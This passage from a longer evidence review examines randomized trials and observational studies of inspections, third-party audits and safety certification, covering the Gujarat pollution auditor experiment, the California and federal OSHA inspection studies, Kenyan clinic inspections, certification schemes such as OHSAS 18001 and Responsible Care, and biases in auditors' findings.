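Gujarat's regulator had a record of punishing polluters. In the year before the experiment, it cited about a quarter of the plants for violations and cut off utilities at about one in ten. Honest reports gave plants a reason to clean up only because the plants expected the regulator to act on them. A regulator that rarely punishes anyone could adopt the same reform and get accurate reports without any reduction in pollution.

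The reform also relied on a quantity that two teams could measure days apart with the same equipment, and no comparable measurement exists for whether an AI developer's argument that its model is safe is sound. Violations in Gujarat were common enough that rechecking one reading in five caught many false reports, but rechecking at that rate would catch few if the faults were rare.

The old system was unusually bad, with reports selling for less than the cost of the laboratory work. A similar reform would help less where auditors already do most of the work they are paid for. Even within Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues expect smaller gains at the larger plants, whose auditors are mostly nonprofit institutions with reputations to protect. They also suggest longer assignments in fields like financial auditing, where a new auditor needs time to learn the client's books. The researchers acknowledge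 the risk that auditors and backcheckers will collude, and two years may have been too short for this to begin.

### What Gujarat and India adopted

The regulator's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and backchecks in 2012, but the changes needed the High Court's consent and took effect only in 2015. Software now assigns auditors across the state, and plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that the new guidelines also required someone to double-check auditors' work. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a review by the organization that helped fund the experiment, found that on-site backchecks still hadn't begun four years later and that officials were instead reading through the audit reports themselves. Officials gave no reason for the delay, but 3ie suggests that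 the cause may have been limited staff and money or resistance from existing auditors.

Gujarat adopted a weaker package than the one the researchers had tested. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL reports measurements of auditors' accuracy after 2015, so it is unclear how much of the original improvement lasted. The evidence still seems to come from one trial.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar schemes but didn't adopt them. Neither state already had a corps of third-party auditors or a court order to support such a scheme, and as of 2019 both still let plants certify their own compliance in a yearly statement.

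India's environment ministry issued national Environment Audit Rules in August 2025. According to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a commentary by two law students, the rules assign auditors at random but don't require anyone to publish the audit reports. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails, provided the official gives written reasons and a senior civil servant approves. The students object that this makes private audits merely advisory, and suggest that regulators review a random subset of audits instead. Deccan Chronicle's *National Productivity Council To Act As Designated Agency For Environment Audit* reports that the ministry has put the council, a government body, in charge of registering auditors and monitoring their performance.

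## Randomized trials of government and health inspections

The Gujarat auditor experiment compared two kinds of outside check, so it couldn't show how plants would behave without one. Trials of government inspection come closer to showing this, because most of their comparison sites had to obey the same rules but received fewer visits or none. The American trials also count injuries, which matter more to workers than whether an auditor's report was honest.

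### Why the choice of site has to be random

About half of American workplace safety inspections follow a complaint or an accident, according to Levine's (2012) testimony to Congress. Inspected workplaces therefore tend to have more injuries than others, so simply comparing the two groups can make inspections look useless or even harmful.

Comparing the same workplace before and after a visit creates the opposite error. Suppose a warehouse averages ten injuries a year but has eighteen in one unlucky year. An inspector then visits, and the next year's count is ten. The count would probably have fallen anyway, but the visit appears to have prevented eight injuries. If a lottery decides which workplaces get a visit, unlucky years are about equally common among visited and unvisited workplaces, so comparing the two groups avoids both errors.

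Choosing workplaces for inspection at random doesn't fix bad injury data, however. Inspectors often find that a company's injury log is incomplete and tell it to keep a fuller one, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even if the workplace has become safer.

### The California study

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. All were single-site firms with at least ten employees, and each inspected firm was matched to the one closest in number of employees in the same industry and region. The study measured injuries using workers' compensation claims, because an inspection gives a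 company no new reason to record those differently.

| Outcome | Change at inspected firms | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | −9.4% | −16% to −2% |
| Cost of injuries | −26% | −40% to −8% |
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2.0% to +3.0% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

(The published intervals for injuries and costs appear to be on a logarithmic scale, so the table gives them converted to percentages.)

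The fall in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period the team studied. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6 percent of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. The team therefore found no sign that inspections eliminated jobs or put firms out of business, although the confidence interval for sales includes a substantial loss.

Levine estimates that each inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000. Most of that saving is in indirect costs, such as lost production, which he extrapolated from a survey of business executives. The estimate of direct savings in compensation costs, about $33,000 over five years, is better supported. Neither figure subtracts what firms spent to make their workplaces safer.

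Levine describes the study as a randomized controlled trial, the "gold standard" of evaluation, but CLEAR, the US Department of Labor's service for grading research, classes it as nonexperimental and rates the evidence "moderate". The researchers knew which firms Cal/OSHA had chosen but did not have the full list it chose from, so they built the comparison group by matching. That group might include firms that Cal/OSHA picked but never inspected. CLEAR's classification seems right, but its reviewers also found that injuries at the two groups of firms had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes a large hidden difference between the groups less likely.

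The 9.4 percent reduction in injuries measures only the effect of receiving a visit. Under the compliance condition p × d × F ≥ c, a company also responds to the chance of a visit before an inspector arrives. Both groups of firms faced that chance, so any injuries it prevented are not counted in the estimate. An agency that stopped inspecting altogether might therefore give up a considerably larger reduction in injuries.

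### The federal trial

The same three researchers, Johnson, Levine and Toffel, then studied a program with a true lottery. Under Site-Specific Targeting, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sent inspectors to workplaces with unusually high injury rates. According to the appendix to the researchers' paper, OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries each year. It put the roughly 3,500 with the worst rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 or so on a secondary list. If a local office couldn't visit every workplace on its list, it entered the number it could manage, and software picked that many at random.

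The inspectors arrived unannounced, walked through the site and discussed what they found with managers. OSHA typically fined companies for violations, though it often reduced the fine if they fixed the problem immediately. The researchers used the lotteries held between 2001 and 2010 to study 13,251 workplaces, more than half of them in manufacturing.

Two sources report different results from this trial. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the work, reports the analysis the team specified in advance. Over the inspection year and the next three, workplaces that the lottery picked had 3 percent fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. About 80 percent of them were inspected, and for those the estimated fall was 4 percent, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7 percent of the time, so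 Arnold Ventures calls the result "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence". *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) instead reports 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, a fall of 9 percent.

Much of the gap probably comes from inspections in the comparison group. Of the workplaces not picked in the first draw, 28 percent had received an inspection under the program by the end of the fourth year after it. Averaged over those four years, the share of workplaces already inspected was only about 50 percentage points higher among those the lottery picked. A 3 percent difference in serious injuries between the groups would then imply that an inspection reduced them by roughly 6 percent. The longer follow-up may account for some of the rest. A cautious reading is that an inspection prevented between 4 and 9 percent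 of serious injuries, though the true effect may be smaller.

The injury data are also weaker than California's, because workplaces reported their own injuries to OSHA. A company that has just been inspected may underreport injuries to avoid another inspection. Johnson and colleagues focused on injuries that kept people off work, which are harder to leave out, and reran the analysis without companies that OSHA had cited for poor recordkeeping. They acknowledge that they can't observe how much bias remains.

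### Choosing whom to inspect

OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1 percent of the workplaces they oversee each year, so their choice of which to inspect matters a great deal. OSHA ranked workplaces by past injury rates. Johnson and colleagues applied machine learning to the lottery data and estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most. Inspecting the workplaces likely to have the most injuries would have prevented nearly as many. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, published in The Regulatory Review, they estimated that better targeting could have meant up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade.

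One reason is that an agency can learn little about current conditions from a bad year, as in the warehouse example. Another is probably that OSHA ranked workplaces by injuries per worker, while the models predicted the number of injuries, which favors larger sites. The gains come from simulations, not a trial of the new rules, but the researchers found similar benefits when they trained their models on the 2001–2006 lists alone and tested them on later lists.

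An agency can predict injuries from ordinary records, but to predict where a visit will help, it needs to know what happened at similar workplaces with and without a visit. That is hard to learn unless the agency chooses some sites at random. An agency that wants to keep improving its targeting therefore has a reason to keep some of its visits random, even if those visits prevent fewer injuries than targeted ones would.

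### More inspections in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested the simplest remedy for weak enforcement, more frequent inspections. They worked with the same pollution regulator as in the auditor experiment, but its own staff did the checking. According to J-PAL's summary, the trial covered 960 heavily polluting plants, 481 of which were to receive extra inspections. Each of these 481 was due one visit early in the year and had a 66 percent chance, decided by lottery, of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year. Theplants in this group received more than twice as many inspections as the comparison plants, but compliance rose only slightly.

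Duflo and colleagues attribute the weak result to targeting. Inspectors found fewer extreme violators on the added visits than on the visits the regulator chose itself. When it chose which plants to visit, the regulator inspected half of them less than once a year but might make ten visits to a plant it expected to be among the dirtiest. The researchers built a model of these choices and estimated that inspections targeted by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

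A visit to an average plant did so little because the regulator rarely threatened to close plants that were only slightly over the limit. For those plants, F in the compliance condition was close to zero, so doubling p made little difference. Extra visits would probably have done more if the regulator had also penalized ordinary violations.

In Gujarat, the loss from taking away officials' choice of which plants to inspect seems to have outweighed any benefit from keeping them from sparing friends, which is a common argument for fixed or random schedules. But Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about how much plants polluted, and they estimate that better monitoring would reduce emissions. These findings are compatible with assigning auditors at random, because a regulator can decide which plants most need a visit and still use a lottery to decide which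 auditor goes.

### Clinics and hospitals

*Randomized Regulation* (Bedoya, Das and Dolinger, 2023) reports on a trial, run with Kenya's health ministry, of a reform that introduced regular inspections of health facilities. The trial covered 1,348 public and private facilities, many of them one-room clinics, in three counties. Before the reform, inspectors visited about 4 percent of facilities a year. Under the reform, they gave each facility a percentage score on a 471-item checklist that included equipment and infection control.

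The inspector recommended immediate closure if a facility scored below 10 percent or had no valid license. A facility that scored 11 to 40 percent had three months to improve, and one that scored 41 to 60 percent had six. Either could face closure if it hadn't reached a higher category by the third inspection. Facilities above 60 percent faced no such threat, but 97 percent of facilities scored 60 percent or less in the researchers' survey before the trial.

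Closing one clinic sends its patients to others nearby, so Bedoya and colleagues grouped the facilities into 273 local markets and assigned each market to a group by lottery. Inspectors visited facilities under the new system in 186 markets, and in 96 of those they also posted a letter grade where patients could see it. The other 87 markets continued under the old system.

Three to eight months after the inspections ended, the researchers' own staff scored the facilities again. The average facility in the inspected markets scored 0.49 standard deviations higher than the comparison group. The gain was 0.58 among private facilities and 0.31 among public ones, which received no extra money for improvements. For licensed private and nonprofit facilities, the difference was 8.8 percentage points on the checklist, or 23 percent. Patients didn't pay more on average or use health care less. Posting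 the grades had no measurable additional effect.

Facilities that stayed open and improved accounted for 87 percent of the gain, and closures contributed little. Unlicensed private clinics in the inspected markets were 8.9 percentage points more likely to shut, but new ones opened and others reopened, often without a license. Inspection was also cheap compared with a mentoring program for private facilities in Tanzania, which cost 26 to 28 times as much (more than $8,000 per facility) and raised scores by 4.4 percentage points.

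The trial's main weakness is its outcome measure. The researchers scored facilities on the same checklist that the inspectors used, and every facility had received a copy beforehand. Bedoya and colleagues reply that facilities didn't just fix the easy items, since the largest improvements were in buildings, equipment and supplies. But installing a sink doesn't ensure that staff wash their hands, and before the trial staff followed hand-hygiene rules in only 2 percent of the situations that called for it. The researchers had no data on infections or deaths, partly because 45 percent of deaths in Kenya go unregistered. They also chose the inspectors from the top performers on a training course, so a national program with ordinary recruits might achieve less.

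A Norwegian project measured an outcome closer to patients' survival. In 2015 the Norwegian Board of Health Supervision, which is responsible for inspecting health care, began a four-year study of whether inspections help emergency departments detect and treat sepsis sooner. *Early diagnosis of sepsis in emergency departments, time to treatment* presents the first part, which used records from 24 hospitals to measure treatment delays and their association with deaths. These are baseline measurements, so they don't show whether the inspections helped.

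A Danish trial by Ehlers and colleagues tested whether accreditation surveys, the visits that decide whether a hospital keeps its accreditation, work better unannounced. According to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*, an Australian research protocol, they found that unannounced surveys were no more effective at detecting quality problems. This counts against the economic argument that notice gives a company time to hide violations. Perhaps hospitals can't hide much in the time they get. A department can tidy a storeroom before a survey, but it can't easily retrain its staff or replace a year of patient records. If so, the Danish result is a poor guide to factories that can switch on a filter for the day of an inspection.

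The Joint Commission, the American accreditation body, had already moved to unannounced visits in 2006. In 2017 Australia tried short-notice visits, for which the notice can be 48 hours, and later made them compulsory for all hospitals. Ehlers and colleagues didn't examine whether the possibility of a surprise visit changes how staff behave the rest of the year, which is the benefit supporters usually claim.

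Before the Kenyan trial, there was little good evidence on health inspections. Flodgren and colleagues reviewed it in 2011 and 2016 for Cochrane, a network that compiles medical evidence. According to Bedoya and colleagues, the reviewers found only two eligible studies, both of inspections that came with extra support, and were "uncertain" whether inspection had any effect. This uncertainty reflects a lack of studies and shouldn't be taken as evidence that inspections fail.

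### Why the results differ

The table leaves out Norway, where the published figures are only a baseline, and the Cochrane review, which is not itself a trial.

| Trial | Inspector | Sanction | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California workplaces | State safety agency | Fines | Compensation claims for injuries | 9.4% fewer |
| US high-injury workplaces | Federal safety agency | Fines, often reduced for quick repairs | Injuries causing time off work, as reported by employers | 4% to 9% fewer per inspection |
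| Gujarat plants | State pollution regulator | Closure or loss of utilities, mostly for extreme violators | Compliance with emission limits | Slight improvement |
| Kenyan clinics and hospitals | Government health inspectors | Closure if scores stay low | Score on a safety checklist | 0.49 standard deviations higher |
| Danish hospitals | National accreditation body | Loss of accreditation | Quality problems detected | No gain from surprise visits |

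The effects are in different units, so the table can't show which program worked best. Kenya's looks large partly because a checklist score is easier to raise than an injury count is to lower. The contrast between Kenya and Gujarat still fits the compliance condition well. Kenya went from almost no visits to regular ones, and nearly every facility scored low enough to be at risk. In Gujarat, the additional visits went to plants that mostly faced little risk from them. The Danish trial compared two ways of inspecting the same kind of hospital, so it can't show how hospitals would fare without inspection.

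Fear of penalties can't explain everything, though. In Kenya the gains were largest among the facilities with the highest scores, which had the least reason to worry about closure. Bedoya and colleagues suggest that better clinics invested to stay ahead of improving rivals, but they describe this as speculative. Levine mentions that inspections in California could also have helped by providing information or by increasing attention to safety afterward. A manager who learns that a machine lacks a guard may fit one to prevent injuries. Inspectors can help in this way only if they know more about a hazard than the company does, or at least notice what its staff have stopped seeing.

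Most of these trials measured common problems, such as injuries, excess pollution and poor hygiene, and none measured rare disasters. Researchers could detect a 9 percent fall in serious injuries in the federal trial because workplaces had about five each a year. Suppose they had studied an accident that strikes one workplace in 10,000 each year, and inspections halved its frequency. Over five years they would expect about two such accidents among the workplaces the lottery picked and five among the rest, a gap that could easily arise by chance.

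## Studies of certified facilities and of auditors' records

Companies choose whether to seek a safety certificate, whereas an inspectorate can choose sites to visit at random. Researchers who study certification therefore have to separate the certificate's effect from existing differences between companies that seek one and companies that don't, and they often can't do so completely.

### How selection effects arise

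Suppose an industry has 100 factories of equal size. Fifty are careful and have 2 injuries a year each. The other fifty are careless and have 6 each. Forty of the careful factories and ten of the careless ones get certified, without changing how they work. The certified factories then average 2.8 injuries a year and the others 5.2. A researcher who compared the two groups would find 46 percent fewer injuries at certified factories, even though certification prevented no injuries.

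Buyers can still use the certificate to find a safer supplier, but it doesn't help a regulator reduce injuries. If the regulator made certification compulsory, all 100 factories would hold certificates, the average would still be 4 injuries, and buyers could no longer use certificates to identify the safer factories.

The usual remedy is to compare changes instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose injuries fall by 25 percent at the certified factories after certification and by 10 percent at the others over the same years. An industry-wide cause probably explains the shared 10 percent, which leaves a fall of about 17 percent to attribute to certification (0.75 ÷ 0.90 = 0.83). Researchers usually match each certified factory with uncertified ones of similar size and type as well.

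These methods cancel out lasting differences, such as a careful owner, but not changes that coincide with certification, such as new machinery.

### Certificates for managing workplace safety

OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for how a company manages workplace safety. A certified site needed procedures for tasks such as identifying hazards and investigating accidents, but it didn't have to reach any particular injury rate. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) linked certification records from 1995 to 2016 with the injury figures that American workplaces report to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. After certification, these fell by a further 20 percent relative to matched workplaces, and cases that led to a job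 transfer or restricted duties fell by 24 percent.

LRQA's *The Future in Focus* (2022), a podcast from a company that sells certification, gives figures from an earlier version of the research. The odds that a workplace would adopt the standard within two years were 21 percent lower for each additional injury or illness there, and 36 percent lower for each additional case serious enough to cause lost working time. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified workplaces would therefore have overstated the benefit of certification.

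Ten certification bodies supplied just over 1,300 certifications, but the analysis included only roughly 300 certified establishments, according to BSI, another certifier. The government survey covers only a sample of workplaces each year, so many certified sites probably never appeared in it at a useful time. BSI also claims that the research could "conclusively prove" the value of such a standard, but a matched comparison of a few hundred sites cannot do that. The estimate for the most severe injuries was imprecise in the earlier version.

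A larger Danish study, *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024), found the same selection effect but no benefit afterward. It used a national accident register to compare 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety systems with 12,297 that didn't. Two years before certification, the adopters' risk of a severe accident was already 14 percent lower than the others'. Three years after, it was 15 percent lower, so certification had made almost no difference. The adopters' relative risk of any reportable accident hadn't fallen either.

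Dyreborg and colleagues point out that workplaces may have improved while preparing for certification. A comparison that starts two years before certification would miss improvements made earlier. But more than two years seems a long time to prepare for an audit, so I think selection more likely explains most of the 14 percent, though the register data can't show which explanation is right.

Companies that seek certification aren't always safer to begin with. According to LRQA, two smaller Spanish studies found that they had worse accident records than other companies. Perhaps some wanted help, or wanted to reassure customers after a bad year. If so, some of their later improvement would have happened anyway, as with the unlucky warehouse whose injury count returned to normal after an inspector's visit.

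### Canadian certificates and the reward for fewer claims

Several Canadian provinces offer a Certificate of Recognition to firms that pass a safety audit. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification* (McLeod and Macpherson, 2024) matched 14,377 certified firms in Alberta with 11,338 uncertified ones from 2000 to 2015. Injuries that kept someone off work fell by 14 percent more at the certified firms. Disabling injuries, a separate measure, fell by only 3 percent more, and the confidence interval reached zero.

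Alberta's reward scheme may be one reason for the gap. According to *An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program*, a brief on the Alberta research, certified firms could receive up to 20 percent off their workers' compensation premiums if their claim costs fell below a predicted level. A firm can earn the discount partly by preventing injuries and partly by giving injured workers light duties, which keeps their injuries out of the lost-time figures. The Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates*, which summarizes results from two provinces, reports no similar fall in injuries without lost time. It also reports no effect among employers with ten or fewer workers that used Alberta's simplified version of the program.

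The newest study of these certificates, Macpherson and McLeod's *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system lead to...* (2026), matched 346 certified firms in Ontario with 310 others between 2009 and 2020. Lost-time injuries fell by 28 percent more at certified firms, while injuries without lost time didn't change relative to the other firms. "High-impact" injuries also fell, by 20 percent. If those injuries are as serious as the name implies, moving injured workers to light duties can't easily explain the fall. However, the benefit appeared only in construction, and Macpherson and McLeod warn that hidden selection may account for some of it there.

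| Setting | Certified sites or firms | Outcome | Difference from uncertified sites or firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1995–2016 | About 300 | All injuries and illnesses | Fell 20% more after certification |
| Denmark, 2010–2018 | 805 | Severe accidents | 14% lower two years before certification, 15% lower three years after |
| Alberta, 2000–2015 | 14,377 | Lost-time injuries | Fell 14% more |
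| Alberta, 2000–2015 | 14,377 | Disabling injuries | Fell 3% more |
| Ontario, 2009–2020 | 346 | Lost-time injuries | Fell 28% more |
| Ontario, 2009–2020 | 346 | Injuries without lost time | No difference |

An older study of a different certificate shows how hidden selection might work. In *How the ISO 9001 Standard for Quality Management Systems Affects Employees*, Levine and Toffel (2008) followed nearly 1,000 Californian companies and found that those with a quality-management certificate were far more likely to survive than matched companies without one. Among the survivors, sales, employment and pay grew faster at the certified companies. Certification may have helped them, but companies with good prospects may also be more willing to pay for a certificate. Growing companies can also afford new equipment, which could reduce injuries even without an audit.

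Ontario has since tried paying firms for each step they complete in a safety program, without requiring them to finish it. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (2026) found some evidence of fewer injuries, but only among certain kinds of firms and over certain follow-up periods. Covid-19 claims obscured much of the effect on lost-time injuries.

The American and Danish results remain hard to reconcile. They count different injuries, and the American results cover far fewer sites. Together with the Canadian studies, they make it plausible that certification has a modest benefit in some industries, particularly for larger firms. The evidence that a certificate can identify a safer workplace is much stronger than the evidence that certification will make a dangerous workplace safe.

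### Responsible Care without outside certification

Researchers have studied one chemical industry program both before and after it required outside certification. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade body, set up Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Member companies had to adopt codes containing more than 100 management practices. Each year they assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive.

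The codes asked for "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) notes that a company could in principle meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

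King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that companies report to the Environmental Protection Agency. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals, then compared each facility's emissions with the amount they would expect from its size and line of business. Membership was more common among large companies, well-known ones and those that polluted more than their peers. (To measure how well known a company was, they asked business students whether they recognized its name or brands.)

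Because dirtier companies were joining, comparing pollution levels would make the program look harmful even if it had no effect. King and Lenox therefore compared how fast members and nonmembers improved. In their main analysis, members improved more slowly than nonmembers. When they controlled for every fixed difference between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Neither analysis gave any sign that membership sped up improvement.

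The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, nonmembers improved faster than before, while members improved at the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have turned public attention toward the companies that hadn't joined. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

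Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used instrumental variables to address selection. The method requires something that pushes a company to join the program but does not otherwise affect pollution at the plant being studied. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs the company less because it has to do some of the work anyway. But that pressure gives Dow no direct reason to clean up a plant in Louisiana. If plants whose owners joined for such reasons pollute differently from other plants, the program is the likely cause.

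Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that the program raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to equivalent plants outside it. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase would cancel roughly four years of that decline. The estimate would be biased if a company such as Dow used what it learned at its New Jersey plants to reduce pollution at its Louisiana plants. But this bias would make the program look better than it was, so it can't explain the estimated increase.

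The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. In the earlier draft, which used fewer plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no clear average effect on pollution relative to plant size, and found increases of 7 to 9 percent in air pollution in only some versions of the analysis. It is reasonable to conclude that the program didn't reduce pollution and may have increased it. Membership could have done harm by giving companies some protection from critics, who couldn't easily tell committed members from nominal ones.

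### Fewer accidents but no less pollution

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got the opposite result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3 percent. They counted only accidents that killed someone or hospitalized at least three people.

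Member plants had more of these accidents than nonmembers. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran on their research, gives yearly rates of 1.59 per 100 plants for members and 1.12 for nonmembers. The program appears to reduce accidents only after a correction for the kind of company that joined. The correction on the slides implies that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the program, nearly four times the nonmembers' rate. That is possible if members ran much more dangerous processes, but it seems high.

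The correction relied on rules for hazardous air pollutants. Companies that had to cut these pollutants by law gave up little by joining, and the researchers argue that filtering the air leaving a plant doesn't prevent explosions inside it. Their estimate would be too favorable if the rules also made companies more careful about safety. The data included only 304 accidents, and the main estimate on the slides is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. When the researchers instead matched member plants with similar nonmembers, the estimated benefit shrank to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 30 percent. I would trust the smaller figure more, although matching can't remove differences that nobody recorded.

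If the fall in accidents is real, the costs and benefits to companies probably explain why pollution didn't fall too. An explosion costs a company money in damage, liability and insurance, whereas many of the toxic emissions in the data were legal and cost it nothing. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran add that managers can prevent some accidents by paying more attention, and that workers willingly help because they don't want to get hurt. Cutting emissions usually requires new equipment. A chief executive who must sign a yearly safety report and face other executives at regional meetings may well start asking about pressure valves, but is less likely to approve an expensive filter that no law requires.

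Self-assessment may therefore work better where a company already bears most of the cost of a failure. This fits the compliance condition from economic theory, in which a low cost of complying can make up for weak enforcement. It also means that a finding about one hazard can't be assumed to apply to another, even within the same program and plants.

### Responsible Care after certification became compulsory

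In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced that its members would need independent certification. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business article by King, cites a federal report that said his research with Lenox had directly helped the program improve. The council launched certification in 2005 and gave members until the end of 2007 to complete their audits. Accredited firms audited headquarters and plants, and companies had to renew their certificates every three years.

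*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), a preliminary draft, compares air emissions from plants run by members of a voluntary program with those from other chemical plants between 1995 and 2010. Emissions fell in both groups, and certification made no statistically significant difference to how fast they fell at members' plants. Members polluted more than nonmembers throughout the period.

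The analysis treats every member as certified from 2005, though many may not have been audited by then. If so, it would understate any real effect in the first years. The estimated effect did point toward lower emissions, so a small benefit is possible.

Certification may have failed to cut emissions because certifiers checked whether a company had a system for setting goals and tracking its progress, rather than whether its emissions were under a limit. OHSAS certifiers took much the same approach to safety. A company could hold a valid certificate and still release as much as the law allowed. Certifiers also had less to add as government rules expanded. Vidovic and colleagues report that these rules covered 13 percent of the program's original activities in 1988 and 75 percent by 2002.

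The evidence on ISO 14001, the environmental standard the council modeled its certification on, is more encouraging but mixed. In the literature Vidovic and colleagues review, the two most systematic comparisons found that certified facilities cut pollution more than uncertified ones, but another study found no link between certification and lower emissions.

King and Lenox had suggested that self-regulation needs sanctions from "informed outsiders". Responsible Care later added outside certifiers, but they examined management systems, and the results so far concern emissions. Certification might have done more to prevent accidents than to reduce emissions, because the program had shown more promise on accidents from the start.

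### Accredited hospitals and survey weeks

American hospitals can qualify for payments from Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, by getting accreditation from a private body or passing a state agency's inspection. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam and colleagues, 2018) compared about 3,300 accredited hospitals with about 1,100 that relied on state inspection, using records of more than 4 million Medicare patients. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2 percent died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6 percent at state-inspected ones. For common operations, the death rate was 2.4 percent in both groups.

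In this comparison, private accreditation, which hospitals pay for, had at most a small advantage over government inspection. Even that advantage may come from selection, because accredited hospitals tend to be larger and more urban, and statistical adjustment may not remove all the effects of having more specialists. Both groups had an outside check, so the comparison can't show how hospitals would perform without one.

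Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) avoided this problem in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* by comparing each hospital with itself. They looked at Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals in the week of an unannounced accreditation visit, and in the three weeks before and after it. Patients don't know when a visit will happen, so those admitted that week should be similar to those admitted in the other weeks.

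In survey weeks, 7.03 percent of patients died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent in other weeks. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 830 admissions. The 95 percent confidence interval, 0.01 to 0.22, only just excludes zero. The drop was larger at major teaching hospitals, from 6.41 percent in other weeks to 5.93 percent in survey weeks. The researchers couldn't observe what staff did differently.

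If the effect is real, hospitals can save more patients than they usually do, and some of the improvement lasts only while inspectors are present. Staff may wash their hands more often or concentrate harder when someone might be watching. An inspector who judges ordinary care by what happens during a visit will then overrate it. Unannounced visits can stop a hospital from preparing beforehand, but staff can still behave differently once the inspectors arrive. Longer visits might help, because people find it hard to keep up unusual effort for months. Checking records from ordinary weeks might also help, because they would be harder to improve for the occasion.

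### What predicts an auditor's findings

Auditors' records can show whether the number of problems they report depends on something other than conditions at the site. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when someone on the audit team had visited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when the team was all male.

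The payment result agrees with the Gujarat experiment, in which auditors reported more honestly once plants stopped choosing and paying them, but it is weaker evidence because nobody assigned payment at random or rechecked the factories. Factories that pay for their own audits may have fewer violations. An auditor may also find fewer violations on a second visit because the factory has fixed those found on the first, although statistical controls for past audits reduce this concern. The results on training and team makeup are useful because a buyer or regulator can change both without changing who pays.

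Competition between checkers can have a similar effect to payment by the client. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle-emissions tests from more than 11,000 private testing stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The state capped prices, so leniency was one of the few ways stations could compete.

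Stations don't open at random, and drivers in areas with many of them may own cleaner cars. The researchers could adjust for each car's characteristics, but not for how well its owner maintained it. The finding that drivers left strict stations is harder to explain by such differences between cars. It supports the theoretical prediction that competition makes certifiers lenient when customers want only a pass, and it suggests that a regulator should be wary of accrediting many rival auditors and letting companies choose among them.

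Government inspectors' findings also vary for reasons unrelated to the site, even though these inspectors have no customers to lose. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) examines about 12,000 food-safety inspections. Inspectors cited nearly 4 percent fewer violations for each additional hour they had already spent inspecting that day. They also cited fewer when a visit was at risk of running past the end of their usual working day, and more when the place they had just visited was in poor condition.

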